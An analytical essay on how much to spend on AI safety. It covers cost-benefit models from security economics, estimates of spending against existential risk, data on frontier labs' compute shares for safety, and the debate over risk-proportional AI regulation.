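| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

The best level of spending quadruples as the probability of harm rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because the company needs many more steps to bring the probability down. It peaks at about $36 million when the probability is 0.973, then falls to zero just below 0.99, where the first million dollars spent prevents less than a million dollars of harm.

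Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its business units. So many people know about the sale that the news will probably leak whatever the firm does, and watching all of them would cost more than it was worth. An AI model whose safeguards any user could remove in a few minutes would be similar.

Whether the best level of spending rises with risk can therefore depend on whether the possible loss is larger or more likely. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a larger loss always justifies at least as much spending if the probability stays the same. At a probability of 0.99, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 raises the best spending from nothing to about 229. A higher probability, however, may justify less spending. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) shows that the best spending never falls as the probability rises if an extra dollar lowers the probability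 by at least as much in a more vulnerable system as in a less vulnerable one. The formula $E/(1+z)$ meets this condition, but $v^{1+z}$ fails it when $v$ is close to one.

The riskiest item may need less safety spending than a less risky one, even when safety work is very effective. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an imaginary manufacturer with 20 sets of data, which differ in value and in the chance of a breach. The example assumes that spending reduces risk fastest for the most exposed data. The set with the largest expected loss, $80 million, should get $3 million of protection, because the first million cuts that loss by $70 million. Another set, with an expected loss of $20 million, should get $4 million.

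A best spending level of zero doesn't make a system acceptable. Both of Gordon and Loeb's formulas take it for granted that the company will keep the information, and applied to AI they take it for granted that the developer will release the system. The last column of the table shows what the system costs society even when the developer spends the best amount. A system that brings benefits of $50 million is worth releasing if the probability of the loss is 0.5 or 0.9. At 0.99 it would cost society $99 million, so the better choice is to leave it unreleased. (Whether a law should forbid its release is a further question.)

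There may also be a better method that nobody has found yet. Suppose that $20 million of research would turn the third system into one like the second. Research, later safety spending and remaining harm would then total about $51 million, far less than $99 million, even though the first million spent on research brings no benefit by itself. A developer that stopped spending because the next dollar did too little would miss this saving. The marginal rule finds the best amount only when returns fall steadily, and research often brings no benefit until it succeeds.

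### A ceiling of 37 percent

Gordon and Loeb proved that under both of their formulas, the best level of spending is always less than $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of the loss expected with no spending. This is their model's best-known result. If it held for AI, half of a system's expected harm would be too much to ask a developer to spend on safety.

Lelarge showed that the bound holds for any formula in which spending has diminishing returns in percentage terms. If one million cuts the remaining harm by 20 percent, the next may cut it by 20 percent or less, but never by more. The proof is short. Let $z$ be the best spending and $H$ the harm that remains. At that point one more dollar prevents one dollar of harm, which is a fraction $1/H$ of what is left. Each earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the original harm $E$ must have been at least $H e^{z/H}$. Dividing $z$ by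 $E$ gives

$$\frac{z}{E} \le \frac{z}{H}\, e^{-z/H} \le \frac{1}{e},$$

because $t e^{-t}$ is never larger than $1/e$. Spending comes closest to the ceiling when it equals the remaining harm, as it nearly does in the second formula at a probability of 0.973.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that the company already has some security in place, so that additional work has no fixed cost, that it is neutral towards risk, and that it decides only once. They left open whether the ceiling held for every formula that met their basic assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, proved that it does not. For threats that a company can remove completely if it spends enough, Willemson found cases within the original assumptions where the best spending comes close to 50 percent of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, it can come close to 100 percent.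 In those extreme cases every dollar removes nearly the same amount of harm, so if any spending is worthwhile, the company should keep spending until almost no harm is left.

Some AI safety measures are probably like this. A barrier between an AI agent and the internet may do little until the developer has closed almost every gap, and closing the last gap may then matter as much as closing any of the others. For such a measure, 37 percent would be a poor guide to how much to spend.

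Attackers can also change the result by responding to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and gains as the defender does. In this model, the defender may do best to spend up to the whole potential loss, without discounting it for probability, and spending based on Gordon and Loeb's model is too low in a wide range of cases. This matters more for the misuse of AI than for accidents, which involve no attacker looking for another way in after a developer fixes a weakness.

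The ceiling also depends on whose losses are counted. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension that adds harm to other organisations and individuals, so that the limit applies to the total. Suppose a system's expected harm is $10 billion, of which only $100 million would fall on the developer. Under the formula $E/(1+z)$, the best level of spending is $9 million for the developer and $99 million for society. A developer that applied the marginal rule perfectly to its own losses would therefore spend less than a tenth of what it should, leaving $1 billion of expected harm instead of $100 million.

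### How the required spending changes over time

Gordon and Loeb's model covers one system at one moment, while Owen Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions describe how much safety work a technology needs as it becomes more capable. He measures both capability and safety by the money or researcher time spent on them, so the tax is the ratio of safety to capability. At a tax of 10 percent, people have spent ten cents on safety for every dollar on capability. This ratio doesn't include expected harm, so it can't be compared directly with Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent.

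For a problem like fireproofing, the required safety investment levels off while capability investment keeps growing, so safety's share of total investment falls. The required safety investment keeps climbing for a problem like computer security. Even a solved problem can leave a small permanent overhead. For example, error-correcting codes, which repair messages garbled in transmission, add a little extra data to every message.

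Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak somewhere in the middle of a technology's development. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only the routine work of using it safely, because nobody has anything important left to discover about it. In between, developers have to pay for research as well as routine. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Invented figures show what such a path would do to a fixed rule:

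| Total spent on capability | Total needed for safety | Safety tax | What a fixed 10 percent would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $8 billion | 8% | $10 billion |

A fixed 10 percent would be ten times what was needed at first and a fifth of what was needed at the peak. To get from the first row to the second, developers would have to spend $5 billion on safety alongside $9 billion on capability. If capability jumped suddenly, nearly all new work might have to go to safety for a while. Cotton-Barratt considers the peak's height its most important feature, followed by how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts. The long-run level matters too, because competition has more time to weaken a permanent commitment.

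The figures in the second column depend on a prior decision about how much risk is acceptable. A stricter limit would raise them all, moving the technology up to another of Cotton-Barratt's contour lines. The marginal rule can help in choosing between contours. Suppose the expected harm in the last row is still $3 billion, and another $1 billion of safety work would halve it. That work is worth doing because it prevents $1.5 billion of harm, but it would not be worth doing if it cost $10 billion.

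Cotton-Barratt expects the contours to lie close together for well-understood problems, where improving safety mostly means adding backups. They may lie far apart for AI, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Two people who accept the same level of risk could then propose budgets that differ by a factor of ten.

### Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes from their model because they consider it unrealistic to assume that a company facing an immense loss is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only the expected loss. A company that dislikes large gambles would spend more on security than a risk-neutral one. Markovits, in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, similarly criticizes the Hand formula for ignoring how widely the possible losses vary. A precaution that makes disasters rarer can be worth buying even if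 it costs more than the average loss it prevents.

A simple way to allow for this is to multiply severe harm by a weight $w$. In the formula $E/(1+z)$, the best spending becomes $\sqrt{wE} - 1$. If the expected harm is 100, a weight of 4 raises the best spending from 9 to 19. The weight is a value judgement, and it matters even more for estimates of what a whole economy should spend to guard against catastrophe. Weighting doesn't help if someone counts human extinction as an infinite loss, because every level of spending then leaves an infinite expected harm, and the formula gives the same result for a careful developer as for a careless one. The only acceptable choice would be to release no system with any chance of causing extinction.

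Irreversible harm also makes waiting more valuable, an effect that a model with a single decision leaves out. Suppose a system would bring benefits of $60 million but has a 50% chance of a hidden flaw that would do $100 million of harm. Releasing it now is worth $10 million on average. If a delay costing $5 million would reveal any flaw, waiting is worth $25 million on average, because the developer would release the system only if it were sound. Now suppose the developer could withdraw a flawed system after $4 million of harm, before it had brought any benefit. Releasing it immediately would then be worth $28 million on average, which is more than waiting is worth.

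Often nobody knows the probability of harm to within a factor of ten. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find the probabilities their model needs. The calculation still works if a developer can put odds on different estimates. Suppose that a system's expected harm is equally likely to be $4 million or $10 billion. Under the formula $E/(1+z)$, the best spending is about $70 million, which is much closer to the $99 million that would be best for the higher estimate than to the $1 million for the lower one. Finding out which estimate is right would be worth up to $39 million, so an expensive test can be a good use of the safety budget even though the test itself doesn't make the system safer.

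Even without knowing the odds, the developer can compare its possible mistakes. If it spends $99 million and the system turns out to be mild, it has wasted about $96 million. If it spends $1 million and the system turns out to be dangerous, society is $4.8 billion worse off than it needed to be. That is a strong reason to lean towards caution when the size of the harm is in doubt, but a weaker one when it is unclear whether the safety work does anything, because the $99 million might then barely reduce the danger.

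## How much to spend against catastrophic risk, and who gives up what

Human extinction is the worst outcome that people attribute to AI, and both its likelihood and the value of safety work against it are uncertain. Economists can still put a price on a small chance of it, because governments already do this for other small risks of death. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, did so for the United States and concluded that the country should probably spend at least 1 percent of its GDP, or roughly $290 billion a year, on reducing the risk. The conclusion depends mostly on how much safety the money would buy, which nobody has measured.

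### From Covid to a share of GDP

Jones starts with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans, treated in the paper as a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The 0.3 percent also counts people who died despite the precautions, while the benefit of the precautions is the deaths they prevented.

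The official value of a life is a firmer starting point. US agencies use about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to escape a one-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. At that rate, escaping a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP. This is a ceiling on what people should pay to remove the whole risk, not yet a recommendation.

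To get a recommendation, Jones models a typical person who divides an income $y$ between consumption $c$ and safety spending $x$. The probability of extinction, $\delta(x)$, falls as spending rises. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y,$$

where $u(c)$ is the benefit of consuming now, $V$ is the value of the rest of the person's life, and $\beta$ discounts it because it comes later. If $s$ is the share of income that goes to safety, the marginal rule gives

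$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v.$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and $v$ is the value of a remaining life measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so $v$ is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an $\eta$ of 0.01, which Jones considers a cautious guess, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

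The full model replaces the guess about $\eta$ with a formula for how spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and even unlimited spending could remove only half. Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large. These figures count only people alive today. Giving modest weight to future people raises the 15.8 percent to 29.5 percent.

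Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million.

| Simulations | Average best spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP | Runs with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 8.1% of GDP | 65.1% | 33.1% |
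| Some weight on future people | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

This is the basis for the finding that spending at least 1 percent is justified in most scenarios, which Jones repeats in the summary of the chapter published later in 2025. The 65 percent depends on the ranges Jones chose and on Jones's decision to treat every value within a range as equally likely, so it is not the probability that such spending is right.

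### How much safety the money buys

The 15.8 percent of GDP in the January 2025 version is hard to reconcile with the value of the lives at stake. Spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, a reduction worth $50,000 a person, but spending that share of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. The discrepancy seems to arise because the calculation includes the full effect of ten years of spending on the risk but only one year of the cost.

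Counting all ten years of costs reduces the best amount to spend in the baseline to zero. Spending a year's GDP, $85,000 a person, would lower the probability of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. On a rough calculation, some spending would still be worthwhile in fewer than a fifth of the simulations that count only present people.

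It doesn't follow that the country should spend nothing, because the baseline assumption about safety work is also very pessimistic: halving the removable risk costs some $29 trillion. The next table varies that cost, keeps the rest of Jones's baseline, and counts the costs of all ten years.

| Probability of extinction without spending | Halving costs a year's GDP | Halving costs a tenth of that | Halving costs a hundredth of that |
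|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing | nothing | 0.2% of GDP a year |
| 1% | nothing | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 4.3% | 0.8% |

Jones's figure of 1 percent of GDP is therefore still reasonable for a 1 percent risk if spending $2.9 trillion, a tenth of a year's GDP, would halve the removable part. If $290 billion would halve it, the best spending falls to half a percent of GDP, because the country soon has little removable risk left. People who are confident in safety research may thus want a smaller budget than people who are only moderately hopeful about it. The best spending rises with risk in every column, but in the last column a fifty-fold increase in risk raises it less than fourfold.

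No one knows which column is closest to the truth, because no one has observed how spending changes extinction risk, and the accidents that would let us estimate $\eta$ haven't happened. The first few billion dollars could do far more good than the average dollar in a trillion-dollar programme, since there are presumably cheap measures that nobody has paid for yet. But if only a few thousand researchers can do the work, a budget of $290 billion a year would mostly raise their pay and the price of chips until others had trained. A country could start with a smaller budget and raise it as long as the results justified the next increase, which requires much less knowledge than setting a ten-year total in advance.

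### Disputed odds and cheaper ways to save lives

The probabilities are no better known. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The respondents know the technology, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions, and someone who thinks the risk is "very unlikely" may write down 1 percent or 0.01 percent and mean the same thing. Jones uses a baseline of 1 percent, which allows for much exaggeration. But unless safety work is very cheap, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can accept every other step and still reject the conclusion, as the first row of the table shows.

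Someone who accepts the odds may still prefer to save lives in other ways. Suppose the United States spends 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years, and this lowers the probability of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. The spending would save 850,000 American lives on average, at $3.4 million each. That is well below the official value of $10 million per life, but a health programme that saved a life for $100,000 would save 34 times as many people with the same money.

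If the comparison includes everyone in the world, a quarter of a percentage point of risk is equivalent to about 20 million lives, or roughly $145,000 each. And no health programme could spend $2.9 trillion at its lowest cost per life saved, because the cheapest opportunities would run out. So a government with a limited budget should fund the cheap health programme first, but this isn't a reason to spend nothing on AI safety, especially if the first billions spent on it are the most productive.

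Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks only how much to spend to make it safer. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which Jones cites as a fuller treatment, also considers whether to build it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) Growiec and Prettner sort possible futures by how dangerous advanced AI turns out to be and how much richer it makes people, then compare the welfare of a representative person in each. Like Jones, they find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, but in some cases their representative person would rather not have the technology.

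That matches the system in the last section that was best left unreleased because safety work barely helped. But AI's benefits can also justify accepting more risk. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how large a risk of human extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. A delay could also harm someone with an illness that AI might cure.

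### What developers spend now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the share of the company's compute that goes to safety. The figures are part of an effort to let outsiders follow how fast the company is developing AI. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12 percent.

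According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic counted work on alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and evaluations as safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that compute that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Anthropic classified the work itself, though it plans to let independent evaluators verify such figures.

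Measuring compute also misses much of the cost of safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on people than on chips. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers uses almost no compute, while one large training run may use more than a whole safety team does in a year. Safety's share of salaries could therefore be much higher than 6 percent. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, uses publications instead and finds that safety's share of Anthropic's published research has fallen steadily. According to the post, this may only mean that the rest of the company has started to publish more.

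The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public helps convert the 6 percent into dollars, though it does not list safety separately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives the following figures for the first half of 2026.

| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
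| Free access to Claude (estimate) | at most $0.64 billion | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% |
| Total | $8.95 billion | 100% |

If the July week was typical and the two sets of figures cover the same work, safety research used about $360 million of compute in those six months. That was 4 percent of Anthropic's compute bill and about 2 percent of its revenue of $16.3 billion. A full year at that rate would cost some $700 million, and 1 percent of US GDP is about 400 times as much. Even the whole of Anthropic's compute spending is small by that standard. You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, about a seventh of Jones's 1 percent. So frontier developers couldn't reach that level by rearranging their budgets, and most of the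 money would have to come from taxes or from much larger companies. (Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.)

Earlier proposals set higher shares. Bengio and other researchers called for a third of research budgets, which is more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent, though a budget includes salaries. Their appeal was not binding. OpenAI promised 20 percent, but this was a fixed amount of 2023 compute, which shrinks quickly as a share of what a company uses. For example, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and a fifth of that would be about 0.2 percent of its present annual spending. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team it had set up for this work less than a year earlier. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

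### Customers or capability research

A developer that wants to use more compute for safety has to take it from something else, at least until new chips arrive. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments encourage companies to move resources out of the riskiest research if AI's ability to do AI research passes a danger threshold. The resources would go to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI more quickly, so capability research would lose compute and customers may gain some. Gan's paper on frontier compute compares this with taking the compute from customers.

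Gan imagines a single developer during a "takeoff", a period in which AI helps to build better AI and progress accelerates. The takeoff begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. At full speed it lasts 18 months, and the stock of compute doubles every six months. Capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Gan assumed this split, although the 5 percent is close to Anthropic's figure for its research compute. Most of the other inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development.

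The danger in the model is that people lose control of AI for good. Its probability per month is

$$\lambda = \left(h + k\dot F\right)e^{-S},$$

where $F$ is the level of capability and $\dot F$ is how fast it rises. The term $h$ is the risk of having a model of that capability around for another month, and $k\dot F$ is the risk of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both. Slower progress means more months of exposure to each model, but it also gives researchers more time to learn before the next one. Half of what they learn at the starting split needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Tripling that share from 5 to 15 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about 37 percent.

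Taking the extra compute from customers reduces their service for the length of the takeoff but doesn't delay new models. If it comes from capability research instead, customers keep their share of compute but wait longer for better models. Halving the research share from the start, for example, would delay the end of the takeoff by about four months. Each unit of compute taken from research reduces the danger 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers, because the delay gives researchers more time to learn.

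Whether that is worth the wait depends on how much compute customers can use after the takeoff, when capability research no longer needs its half. If they can use all of that half, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so each month of delay deprives them of a great deal. In that case customers should give up compute first, because they lose less that way for the same reduction in danger. If their share stays at 45 percent, a delay deprives them of little, and research should give up compute as well. The answer changes when customers' later share is 63.5 percent.

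That threshold rises with the size of the sacrifice. It is 63.5 percent when customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Each further cut hurts customers more because they have less left, so a larger safety programme should draw more on capability research. At a loss of 34.5 percent, cutting research does less harm than cutting services, however much compute customers can use later.

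How a developer already splits its compute also matters. One that puts most of its compute into capability research can cut that research with less delay, and if the research share is above 64 percent, it should do so even if customers could use all the compute this frees. Gan argues that Anthropic is in this position because at least 73 percent of its compute spending doesn't go to serving paying customers. But that 73 percent includes free users and safety research. Without them, figures from Tom's Hardware put capability research and internal use between 62 and 69 percent, so Anthropic could be above or below the 64 percent threshold.

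In Gan's main scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of services. Their share of compute falls from 45 to about 35 percent, which lets safety's share rise from 5 to nearly 15 percent. Using more of the safety compute early in the takeoff works better than keeping safety's share constant, because knowledge gained early protects for longer. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would reduce either final probability by less than one additional percentage point.

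All four percentages rest on judgement, not on measurement or forecasting. The 75 percent is a judgement in the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan added 25 percent as a lower case. The results, 51 and 14 percent, follow from those starting points and from another judgement, that a 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the 75 percent to 40. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match that judgement, so the model's results aren't evidence that safety research works. Anyone who thinks a year's pause would achieve very little should also expect much less from the extra compute.

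The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff and that a regulator can see and enforce how the developer uses its compute. It accounts for rivals only by limiting any delay to 12 months, and Gan covers competing developers in a companion paper. Under these assumptions, the choice between using compute for customers and using it for research is the same at either starting probability of catastrophe, but the reduction in risk differs. Customers give up the same services in both cases, while the probability of catastrophe falls by 24 percentage points in the more dangerous case and by 11 in the other.

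## The case for obligations that rise with risk, and the objections

In Gan's model, the same sacrifice by customers removes about twice as much risk in the more dangerous case. This is the simplest reason for risk-proportional obligations, which are legal duties that are stricter for developers whose systems could do more harm. Supporters make three different arguments for such a law because it has to be efficient, fair to the companies it burdens, and simple enough to enforce.

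### Efficiency, fairness and feasibility

The efficiency argument is about where to use limited money and staff:

1. Developers and regulators have only so much money and time for safety.
2. They should use it where it prevents the most harm.
3. The same effort usually prevents more harm when it goes into a riskier system.
4. So riskier systems should get more of the effort.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, defends risk-based rules partly on the ground that they let regulators concentrate scarce resources on the systems that pose the greatest risks. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, supported the research. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, describe the same reasoning among environmental regulators, who have to choose which factories and farms to inspect.

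The third premise has exceptions. In *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Cary Coglianese imagines a regulator that can deal with only one of four hazards.

| Hazard | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm prevented | Cost of preventing it | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | –$45 |
| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | –$16 |
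| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

A regulator that targets the largest possible harm picks A and wastes $45. One that targets the largest expected harm picks C, although D does more good for the money. Coglianese argues that the regulator must choose a principle before it can use the figures to decide. The efficiency argument already includes a principle, under which D is the best choice. It therefore supports heavier obligations for riskier systems only where the extra effort reduces the risk enough to justify its cost.

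The fairness argument is about who should pay:

1. Whoever creates a risk for other people and profits from it should pay to reduce it.
2. AI developers create such risks and profit from them, and they would otherwise escape much of the cost.
3. A larger risk usually costs more to reduce.
4. So developers of riskier systems should pay more.

Environmental lawyers call the first premise the polluter-pays principle. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) supports the second, arguing that organisations that build AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it does, and that competition pushes them to put performance first. Kolt concludes that the case for regulation is strong, which is weaker than the claim that payments should rise with risk. The efficiency argument can't replace this argument, because it would hold just as well if taxpayers funded all the safety work.

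The feasibility argument is about what a regulator can enforce and what companies will put up with:

1. Most AI systems can do little harm.
2. Heavy duties on all of them would cost more than they were worth, and no regulator could enforce them.
3. A law that regulators can't enforce, or that companies and voters won't tolerate, protects few people.
4. So the law should ask little of harmless systems and keep its heavy duties for dangerous ones.

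Fry (2025) describes this as the proponents' usual case in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. EU legislators also used it in the AI Act. Recital 26, part of the preamble that explains the Act's rules, calls for duties that fit "the intensity and scope of the risks". The legal principle behind this argument is proportionality, which Mougan and colleagues illustrate with the familiar image of a sledgehammer cracking a nut.

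A hypothetical example shows how much a regulator can gain by being selective. Suppose a law covers 10,000 systems, 50 of them dangerous, and the regulator can examine 500 a year. If it treats them all alike, it examines each one once every 20 years. If it examines the 50 dangerous ones every year, it can still examine each of the others about once every 22 years. But this argument only gives a reason to be lenient with harmless systems. Someone could accept it and still think the duties on frontier developers should be quite modest.

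All three arguments favour action before any harm occurs, whereas courts normally act only after a victim sues. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* explains that waiting works badly for AI because its harms tend to be widespread and hard to trace to a cause, and sometimes haven't happened yet. It also warns that risk regulation has known problems from other fields. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2022) lists several, including harms that people dispute or can't quantify and the lack of ways for the public to take part.

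### Many small risks

Black and Baldwin show that the way a regulator groups risks can hide them. In their example, thousands of farmers each wash a little effluent into a river when they clean their milking parlours. A regulator that scores each farm separately will rate every one as very low risk, even though the risk from the activity as a whole is huge. AI may have the same problem. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, finds that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside the EU's rules, which concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals.

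One objection is that many low-risk systems together may do more harm than one dangerous system, so it may be wrong to assume that effort prevents more harm on the riskier system. A possible reply uses the invented figures for the spam filter and the frontier model. Their expected harms were $10,000 and $200 million a year, so 20,000 filters would do as much harm as the frontier model. Halving the harm from all the filters would save $100 million but cost $200 million, at $10,000 each. Halving the frontier model's harm would save the same amount for $10 million. The total harm from the filters therefore matters less than the cost of reducing it, which is high because somebody has to work on each filter separately.

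The reply fails when one measure can cover all the small systems. If the filters shared a faulty component, and a $1 million repair halved the harm from each, the repair would prevent more harm per dollar than any work on the frontier model. Accumulated harm is therefore a good reason to impose cheap duties very widely, such as installing a standard update, but a poor reason to give every small system the duties of a dangerous one.

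Small harms may also do more damage together than their sum suggests. A river might absorb the effluent of 1,000 farms and lose its fish at 1,100, even if each farm discharges no more than before. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies this idea to AI, suggesting that social and ethical risks that seem far from existential could accumulate past a critical threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) similarly separates harms that simply add up from collective harms, such as the collapse of an institution's ability to function. Inspecting a single system would not reveal a harm of this kind, so a regulator has to monitor the combined effects of many systems as well as each system. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, borrows tools for this from environmental law, including access to information and to the courts for people who can't show that they suffered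 individually.

### Rights at every level of risk

In *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published shortly before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the digital rights group Access Now rejects risk-based regulation altogether. The group calls rights "non-negotiable" and objects to letting companies weigh them against their own operations, especially since companies have an interest in playing down the risks. It therefore rejects the principle that safety effort should simply go where it prevents the most harm, which could let a company leave a violation alone if it was expensive to prevent. The group also doubts that most systems are harmless. For example, software that guesses someone's gender from a photograph systematically misclassifies transgender people, though people usually consider it trivial.

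In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue that the AI Act protects human rights less well because it departs from the rights-based model of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Leufer and Hidvegi have both worked for the digital rights group Access Now. Many academics nonetheless describe the EU's AI rules as fundamentally rights-driven, a consensus that Mei and Sag (2025) dispute in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*.

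Even Ebers, who defends risk-based regulation, thinks it fits badly with fundamental rights, because an act either violates a right or it doesn't, while risk comes in degrees. Risk analysis also measures harm across society as a whole, so an average can obscure a very large harm to a few people. The cigarette lighter case raised a similar difficulty for the Hand formula.

The best reply is probably in a statement by the EU's data protection authorities that Access Now itself quotes. The authorities said that people's rights hold whatever the level of risk, but they also described the risk-based approach as a "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance". An older applicant has the same right not to lose a job because of age whether a corner shop or a multinational uses the screening program. But the multinational turns down thousands of people a year, so the law can reasonably require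 it to run larger and more frequent tests than the shop.

This doesn't completely remove the conflict, because the shop's lighter test will miss some violations that the multinational's test would catch. The law allows this partly to save money. But any affordable test misses something, and critics of risk-based rules have to set a limit too. Access Now wants every developer in every field to show through an impact assessment that its system respects human rights, and it accepts that a risk assessment could then determine what follows. Everyone would have a minimum duty, with further duties graded by risk, so the remaining disagreement is about the minimum. A $20,000 assessment would cost twice the spam filter's expected annual harm, whereas a short questionnaire might cost a few hundred dollars and still catch a system wrongly classed as harmless.

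Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) add in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that courts already judge how serious a violation is. An EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data abroad. The payment didn't make the transfer lawful, so a court can assign a monetary value to a violation without treating the right as something for sale. Where a monetary value seems inappropriate, as with free expression, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking violations by severity instead.

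### Medicine and other valuable uses

A program that reads cancer scans faces heavy duties because its mistakes can kill people, but its correct readings save lives. A rule that counts only the harm would burden some of the most useful systems while leaving alone a program that writes advertising slogans. Ebers objects that the AI Act doesn't compare risks with benefits. Some medical programs, for example, are more accurate than the alternatives but can't explain their results. The EU's medical device rules let a manufacturer argue that the benefits outweigh this drawback, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does.

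One objection to the efficiency argument is that it leaves out the harm that delay and cost can do. Suppose a diagnostic program would save 300 patients a year and kill 20. A six-month test that halved the deaths it causes would save ten lives a year, but the delay would mean a net loss of 140 lives. The program would have to stay in use for 14 years before the test had saved as many lives as the delay lost.

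However, nobody knows the figures of 300 and 20 before the test. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helped decide which American patients needed extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how much care they needed. If the diagnostic program had a 30 percent chance of a flaw that would kill 500 people before anyone noticed, a test that could detect the flaw would save 150 lives on average. The delay would lead to about 98 deaths on average, since it does harm only if the program is sound. Heavy duties can therefore be worth having in medicine, because they show whether the benefit is real.

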